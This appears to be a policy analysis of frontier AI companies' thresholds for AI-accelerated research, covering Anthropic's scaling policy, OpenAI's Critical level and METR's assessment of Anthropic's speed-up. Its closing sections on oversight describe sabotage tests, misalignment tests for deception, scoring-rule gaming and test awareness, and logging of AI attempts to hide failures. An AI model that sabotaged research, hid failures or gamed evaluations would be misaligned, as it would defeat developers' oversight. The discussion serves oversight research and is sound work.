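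Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk assessments. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and need the approval of both if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. An outside reviewer must examine the risk report if it covers a model above the research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. This requirement applies only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. The reviewer can publish criticism but can't overrule the company.

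| Threshold | Measure | Level | Judge | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | How much a model helps researchers | Equal to a strong mid-career engineer for each researcher, from a 2024 baseline | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability, or the time needed for a generational improvement | A superhuman research agent, or a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
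| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | Substantially faster than the historical rate | Google's governance bodies | Tighter security and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do a research team's work | All the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | Google's governance bodies | Tighter security and a safety case |
| Anthropic, replacement of staff | Ability to do the research staff's work | All research scientists and engineers, within five times the cost | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security projects, internal monitoring and published reports; delay only with a clear lead |
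| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of progress in overall capabilities | Twice the earlier pace, with automation a plausible cause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security projects, internal monitoring and published reports; delay only with a clear lead |

To reach Anthropic's threshold of doubling the overall pace of progress, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress if computing power kept growing at the same rate. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase. If computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. On the same assumptions, a fivefold speed-up like OpenAI's would require algorithms to improve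 nine times as fast.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, according to its log of revisions. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write a detailed case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

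In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. This was a sensible way to handle an unclear result, since the report was far less disruptive than a halt and was useful whether or not the model had reached the level.

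Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old structure with one that separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the automated-research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. In the current roadmap, these goals include ambitious security projects and logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the records for threats.

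The stricter standard remains as a recommendation to the industry. Under it, a developer should, among other things, make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. The current table has no entry-level research threshold, but a separate threshold covers models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage an AI company's work.

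Anthropic still promises a delay in one situation. If it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back development as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company says it may pause in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

Version 3.0 defined the acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic chose progress in aggregate capabilities, which is the more demanding reading because doubling researchers' output would not by itself double the pace of progress.

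Anthropic dropped the broader promise mainly because one company's pause might achieve little. It argues in the policy that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Karnofsky adds that the higher levels implied protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach those levels within two years, and he saw no way to be ready without a pause or something close to one, possibly lasting years.

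He also says that under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He felt that pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky expected the change to upset people, and he answers several of their objections. Some critics want promises to be as rigid as possible because flexible ones leave room for motivated reasoning. Others fear that abandoning the promise will encourage rivals to race, or lead regulators to think the companies aren't serious about their safety standards. He concedes that the worry about motivated reasoning is "fair as far as it goes". He replies that no frontier company would have slowed down much because of such a policy, and that regulators are better off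 knowing this.

Anthropic has the better argument about rivals, since a pause by one company does little if others are close behind. But that argument supports binding all the companies, as Anthropic itself says, and doesn't make a weaker promise safe.

The argument about pressure supports the critics at least as much. If a burdensome response tempts a company to misjudge its own models, the company can make the response less burdensome or let someone who won't bear the burden judge the models. Anthropic made the response less burdensome. The year before, Newman and colleagues had argued for outside judgment, pointing out that food and drug companies aren't the sole judges of their own products' safety.

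### The case against OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's promise to halt is the strongest response in the table, but it depends on a definition of the Critical level that critics consider nearly useless. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026), an online essay, argues that the Critical level takes effect too late, that OpenAI certifies itself, and that nobody can measure whether a model has reached that level.

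The complaint that the halt comes too late is mostly right. If "several months" means six, as the essay assumes, six months at five times the old pace adds up to two and a half years of ordinary progress before the halt. The essay's figure is roughly three. OpenAI would also have to halt, with no waiting period, if it had a superhuman research agent. The essay dismisses this trigger as too late to be useful, and a company with such an agent would already have automated much of its research. But OpenAI also says that models it forecasts will reach Critical need additional safeguards during development, so the framework calls for some action before the threshold, though not a halt.

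The framework's text supports the charge of self-certification. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in OpenAI's published test results for GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government evaluator, took part in testing for biological and cybersecurity risks. Google and Anthropic also decide for themselves whether they have reached their thresholds.

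OpenAI also certifies for itself when a halt can end. The framework has an almost identical halt clause for cybersecurity. That clause became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards for the model's release.

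This was consistent with the framework, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard. A requirement to "halt further development" can therefore lead to only a short stop. OpenAI does deserve credit for responding when it could not rule out the danger, before it had firm proof.

The essay is also right that OpenAI leaves its measure vague. The framework doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or give a number for "several months". Its only indication of how long a generation takes is an example in which the speed-up shortens one to four weeks, which implies a 2024 baseline of about 20 weeks.

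The essay goes too far, though, in suggesting that a fivefold speed-up might already be within the measurement error. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long algorithmic improvements take to halve the computing power needed for pretraining, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The two ends differ by a factor of about 3.2, so a fivefold change should stand out, while a doubling might not. Measurements over a few months would be noisier, and the estimate leaves out later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

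Lowering the threshold from five to two makes the rule take effect sooner but makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise. Anthropic deals with this problem by requiring only a plausible link to automation, which leaves more to its executives' judgment.

The essay proposes replacing the speed-up with METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI would halt when the horizon reached two months, about the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference, and an independent body would do the testing. The essay acknowledges that two months is somewhat arbitrary. The time horizon would be much easier to verify than the speed-up, but the testers would need a supply of two-month tasks and a reliable way to score them. Success on those tasks would still not show how fast a company's research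 was progressing.

The essay also objects to what it calls an escape hatch. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 update opened the way to releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and that the changes divided safety experts. The clause is narrower than this suggests. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, find that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

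According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since suggested a series of shared thresholds based partly on a different measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. They want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

Perplexity at least gives a number, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its scores on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

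### Davidson's earlier warning signs

A company could keep a high threshold and add warnings below it, as Davidson (2025) suggests in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a research note he describes as rough. He sets the dangerous level at AI that could triple the pace of software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data, scaffolds and everything else except computing power. At that pace, a company that had been halving the computing power it needed for a given result every 12 months would halve it every four months.

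Davidson wants companies to pause well before that, unless they already have strong protections. His first warning sign is three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. The long period reduces the chance of pausing because of a fluke. If AI were very likely the cause, he would shorten the test to one year's progress in six months. Companies would measure progress every two months and use staff surveys and randomised trials to settle doubts about the cause.

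This warning would come too late if progress jumped suddenly, so the second sign is a test of the model itself. A company might give the model ten AI research tasks to do unaided, and pause if it could do five. The test only has to be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace would almost certainly pass, so it doesn't have to predict the exact speed-up. Some harmless models will pass too, so Davidson would then let a few employees use the model in a trial to see how much it helped them.

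In Anthropic's example, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast, so Davidson's dangerous level is about the same as Anthropic's. His first warning would come when overall progress was 1.5 times as fast as before. Anthropic acknowledges in the July 2026 version of its policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

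Davidson is probably too optimistic in expecting it to be "pretty obvious" to people inside a company whether AI is behind the faster progress. Anthropic thought its own research staff had overestimated how much AI was helping them.

The protections Davidson requires are an even bigger obstacle. A company that sees either sign must be able to keep its weights safe from a well-resourced state, prevent a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, and get an outside body to approve major decisions. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could not reach that standard of security within two years without something close to a pause. If a company adopted Davidson's proposal today, the early warning might therefore lead to a pause of several years.

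## The threshold Anthropic said it had met in November 2026

Anthropic judged its own progress towards automated research three times in 2026. In February it said the risk was very low. In August it said AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and in November it said it had met its threshold. METR, the nonprofit that helped develop if-then commitments, reviewed the first two judgments and spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data before the third.

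### The February report

Anthropic argued in its February risk report that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the report didn't adequately support it.

Part of the evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

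METR also objected that the report's reasoning addressed only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could make research much faster while people still did part of the work. A company in that position could produce dangerous models sooner than anyone had planned for, even though no model could replace its staff.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what it learned after Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. This was a reasonable way to judge Opus 4.6, but it would work poorly for a threshold control because some of the deciding evidence arrived only after the model was in use.

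METR asked for larger surveys, finer answer options and measures that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The threshold now depended mainly on whether progress had doubled or soon would.

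In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of METR's findings, reports that the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was a factor just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the confidential figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

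METR was right to suggest that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. An Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

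METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger is serious.

Anthropic's August judgment is harder to defend because, under the policy, the company meets the threshold if it observes or *expects* a doubling. Its central estimate was already close to 2, and Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work end to end under human supervision, up from almost none. Anthropic therefore needed a good reason not to expect the pace to pass 2 soon, and its belief that the estimate was probably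 too high is not a very strong one.

### What METR was allowed to see

METR published the review on 5 November, along with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic on the study from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any increase was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

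*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently it trained them, and figures for its computing use in different areas. METR also saw staff numbers, attempts to credit progress to particular employees, the volume of code from some research teams, and spending on running AI agents. It interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met with METR frequently and did some of the analysis.

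The scores for unreleased models were especially important. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Because Anthropic used these models internally, METR also looked at when each became available to most Anthropic staff.

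METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse particular requests for data and remove non-public information from the published study. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to models and let it use them for free.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material.

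### How the index measures progress

The main evidence left in the public version is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. Epoch AI designed the original index because no single benchmark can compare models over several years. Early models fail nearly every question on a hard test, and later models answer nearly every question on an easy one correctly.

The index combines many benchmarks, using a method that also appears in exam scoring. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that

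expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

where *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one provide the link between them, just as students who sit two exams show which was harder.

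The slope of a line fitted to the abilities of successive models over time measures the pace of progress. Anthropic fitted such a line to its leading models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Double that pace would be about 27 points a year.

METR found that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

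The confidence interval covers errors in the models' scores but not errors in the scale, which depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. Under different assumptions, the same move from solving hard problems to solving very hard ones may be a small step or a large one. Brinsa reports that when METR varied this assumption, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

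The result was less sensitive to other choices. According to Rodriguez, METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version gave a figure of around 2. Readers can be fairly confident that the finding doesn't depend on one unusual model or test, but less confident that a point means the same thing at both ends of the scale.

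METR also used the redacted evidence in reaching its overall judgment. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The study reports that the team disagreed about this judgment.

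### AI, computing power and staff

METR then had to work out why progress had sped up. It was confident that training compute was not the cause. Anthropic was using more computing power each year, but it had also done so before October 2025, and steady growth in computing power helps to produce steady progress. Computing power could have sped up progress only by growing faster than before, and METR ruled out that explanation.

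New staff were harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. New data or a research breakthrough could also have helped. According to Rodriguez, METR thought causes like these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. It put AI's share at about 80 percent, with a lot of uncertainty.

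The timing offers some support, since progress seems to have sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code unaided for hours. This could speed up progress by making experiments quicker to set up. One researcher said in an interview that coding up an idea once took a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, but that they now test many more. Another described giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked.

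Surveys of employees produced much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The figure for Mythos 5 had been about half that a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because one person's productivity is different from the company's progress.

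Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and the company redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80 percent figure. That figure is best read as an informed guess by people who saw more evidence than anyone else outside the company.

The guess affects whether Anthropic had met its threshold. The policy compares the company's pace with its fastest earlier pace and with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, it added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18. Anthropic's pace without AI would then have been 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that.

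With the same split, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 to be double the pace without AI. That is inside METR's confidence interval but well above its central estimate. METR's main figures therefore don't show that Anthropic had already met the threshold by observation alone, but they make it easier to argue that the company should have expected to meet it, especially if AI's contribution was still growing.

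Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' work, went further. From her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. The two readings differ less than they appear to, because expectations count under the policy.

### Whether anything is likely to slow progress

METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch), which includes a German translation of the study's opening, gives their reasons. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so a much faster pace would probably require a remarkable increase in the other inputs.

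METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training data, and the computing power available for training and experiments. It saw no evidence that any of these would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months, and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it wasn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how close METR came to reaching a different conclusion.

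Rodriguez describes a hyperbolic pattern, in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months. METR's finding is weaker, because failing to see a bottleneck doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up.

### Objections to the doubled pace

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scores could show a single jump instead of a lasting speedup. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs often bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he thinks the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

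Anthropic's earlier figures suggest this is a serious objection. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the company's old trend, while Opus 4.7, a smaller step, was within a point or so of it. At 1.9 times the old pace of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would gain about 26 points in a year. Subtracting a one-off jump of 5.8 leaves about 20, or roughly 1.5 times the old pace. This calculation is cruder than a proper fit, but its result is close to Ord's.

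One reply, reported by Brinsa, is that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump, because a company that had jumped only once would return to its earlier rate of progress. In a second reply, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that benchmark scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. The first reply is more useful because it depends on scores that METR could discuss. The second may well be correct, but readers would have to trust evidence they can't see.

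Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding, but said he was convinced after checking it against public data.

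Rising inference compute could also raise scores, since models often do better when they can spend more processing time on each problem. METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle whether this happened, but METR had data on how much agents spent on the benchmark tasks, which it could use to investigate. The cause matters because the policy requires a plausible link between the doubling and automated research, and longer attempts could raise scores without any faster research.

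Another difficulty is that people chose and specified the tasks. AECI mostly measures work that a program or another model can grade, but a researcher must also decide which problems are worth solving. Earlier evidence from Anthropic showed that models were weakest at choosing problems. The company's threshold concerns its models' *overall* capabilities, so even if the doubling on well-specified tasks were certain, people could still dispute whether the threshold had been met.

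This limitation could also make the index understate what models can do. METR observes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR therefore has reasons to think its estimate may be too high or too low, and the benchmark data can't show which.

The estimates in the table measure slightly different things, which is partly why they vary.

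| Acceleration factor | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as reported by thezvi |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in the confidential August report |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, including unreleased models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's results under different assumptions about task difficulty |
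| About 1.4 | Ord's reading of the scores, allowing for a one-off jump |
| About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 | METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence |

The redactions make this harder to settle. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

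That is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for hiding evidence of how large the speed-up is, because Anthropic could perhaps publish more of that evidence without telling rivals how to copy the speed-up. However, METR acknowledged that it was sometimes difficult even to describe the redactions without revealing sensitive information.

McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shares the final say on Anthropic's risk assessments, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised that Anthropic would, "in the coming weeks", publish its own analysis of its pace and explain where it stood under its policy.

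### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR did its work. In the United States, a company doing this must give investors a prospectus describing its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic filed versions of its prospectus on 26 October, 2 November and 10 November.

In the first version, Anthropic designated no model as having reached the research threshold. By the third, it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Rodriguez says the filing also referred to the current pace of progress. Anthropic didn't announce a response in the filing, only that it was evaluating the implications.

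METR's study came out between the second and third versions, but that doesn't prove it caused the change. Anthropic had been studying the same question and had newer models to consider. The prospectus may also have influenced how Anthropic reported the answer, because investors can sue a company over important omissions in a prospectus. That gives the company a stronger legal reason to be candid than a voluntary safety policy does.

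In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says the model had not met the threshold. This and the statement in the prospectus can both be true, because the card concerns one existing model, while the prospectus concerns the company's pace and the models it expects to build. But someone who read only the system card could easily conclude that Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was.

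### What the determination required

The determination required Anthropic to continue the security projects, monitoring and reports in its policy, but not to stop training. Anthropic's promise to delay development depends on its having a clear lead, and METR's suggestion that it may have been catching up is a reason to doubt that it had one. Rodriguez wants Anthropic to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers, a standard Anthropic hasn't promised to reach on its own.

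It is also unclear whether the determination triggered another outside review. The policy requires that review for a model above the threshold, and if Anthropic based its determination on what it expected rather than what it had observed, there may be no such model yet. The words "observe or expect" allow an earlier warning, but a safeguard that depends on a particular model may then have nothing to apply to.

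The determination also did not establish when Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, nearly four months before the final version of the prospectus. Anthropic could have changed its mind because its models had improved, because it had better evidence, or because it now gave more weight to the word "expect". Depending on the reason, the August judgment may have been wrong in different ways, or not wrong at all.

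## How monitoring of precursor steps works

METR needed about eleven weeks with Anthropic's staff and records to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Under precursor monitoring, every frontier developer would collect that kind of data routinely, in a standard form, whether or not anyone thought a threshold was near.

Chan and colleagues have the most detailed plan for monitoring precursor steps. They propose 14 metrics, which cover how much companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is improving, and the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because agents produce work faster than people can check it. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and can do some of the checking.

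### Ability and actual use

Two of the metrics measure what AI could do if a company let it. The simpler one is a model's score on tests of research work, such as reproducing a published paper. A higher score shows that the model has become better at tasks like those researchers do, but not that anyone has delegated such tasks to it. Most of these tests cover software engineering, so they could also miss an improvement in choosing what to study.

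The other metric comes from experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and teams of both on the same research tasks. If AI alone starts to match the mixed teams, people are contributing less and the company could probably automate more. A better score for the mixed teams shows that human oversight still helps, but only if the people in them mainly reviewed the AI's output rather than dividing up the tasks with it.

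Four more metrics track actual use. One is a survey asking researchers how much time AI saves them, which is easy to run but unreliable. METR found Anthropic's February survey to be weak evidence. People may exaggerate the benefit while a tool is new and underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop mentioning a task once AI does all of it, because they no longer think of it as part of their job, so the savings they report could fall while automation rises.

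Software that tracks what researchers do on their screens would give firmer evidence. A shift from writing code to reviewing code from AI would be a strong sign of automation. The tracking wouldn't show whether the research was going any better, and staff may object to it.

The other two metrics of use measure AI's authority. A company could record how much AI influenced each major decision, such as whether to launch a training run, and could list what its agents may do without a person's approval. A rise in either would mean that AI's mistakes could do more damage. But researchers may play down AI's role in a decision, and a list of permissions describes official policy, which staff may not follow.

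### Computing power, staff and speed

Research automation should also show up in a company's budget. As agents do more of the work, the company should use more of its computing power to run models for its own staff, compared with what it uses to serve customers. Computing should also take up more of the research budget. Chan and colleagues call this the capital share:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

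Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing power for research and $2 billion on salaries and everything else, so its capital share is 80 percent. If it spends another $10 billion on one training run, the share rises to 90 percent, even if AI does no more of the research than before. Records of how the company used its computing power would show why the share rose, so the two metrics are much more useful together.

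A fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI is replacing them, but a rise wouldn't show that it isn't. As long as some tasks still need people, AI may make each researcher more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them. Chan and colleagues would also track the spread in researchers' performance, because a growing spread could mean that some people get far more out of AI than others.

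The most direct measure of speed is how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach a fixed score. If it needs half as much as last year, efficiency has doubled. A faster rise in efficiency would suggest that research was speeding up, but wouldn't show why. Some techniques save more at larger scale, so a company can record growing gains from an old discovery by training bigger models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when trained with a small amount of computing power, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that amount.

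Tests by outsiders can give a different estimate of how fast AI is improving than tests that use a company's internal data. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. METR later used scores that included unreleased models and found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. The two results cover different models and dates, but no outsider could have produced METR's result without Anthropic's data.

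### Quality of oversight

The last four metrics concern oversight, and some are hard to interpret because a rise can be good or bad. For the first, a company tells a model to sabotage an experiment in a sealed-off copy of the company's research environment and measures how often its monitoring catches the attempt. A higher rate means the monitoring has become better at catching that kind of sabotage, but it doesn't show whether models would try it without instructions.

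Tests for misalignment look for tendencies such as deceiving the developer or gaming a scoring rule. If the results get worse, the company needs more oversight, but they may improve only because the model can tell when it is being tested.

The remaining two metrics come from real work. Companies would check samples of AI's code and analysis for defects, recording what kind of review each piece had gone through and when someone found the problem. They would also log every known attempt by an AI system to subvert the research, for example by hiding a failure. A rise in defects or incidents could mean that AI is behaving worse, that it is doing more work, or that the company has become better at spotting problems. Reporting a rate instead of a total adjusts for the amount of work. To adjust for better detection, the company has to keep its checking about the same from one period to the next,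 which it may not want to do.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it does everything. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under a person's close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, work out a solution, build and test it, and put it into use without anyone's involvement.

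By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic made the ratings. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then chose the automation level.

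Work records are a better basis for judging the level of AI involvement in R&D than staff impressions. Having a second model choose the level is also sensible, but two versions of Claude may make the same mistakes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

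The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts towards the headline figure only when it passes from AL3 to AL4, and the difference between close direction and supervision is a matter of degree. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a large number of them up. Publishing the full distribution across all six levels each time would show how much of the rise came from such tasks.

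Anthropic also published figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it was taken and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in a month. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 went to a person. If the number of blocked decisions rises next year, readers won't be able to interpret the rise without knowing whether Anthropic has changed the monitor.

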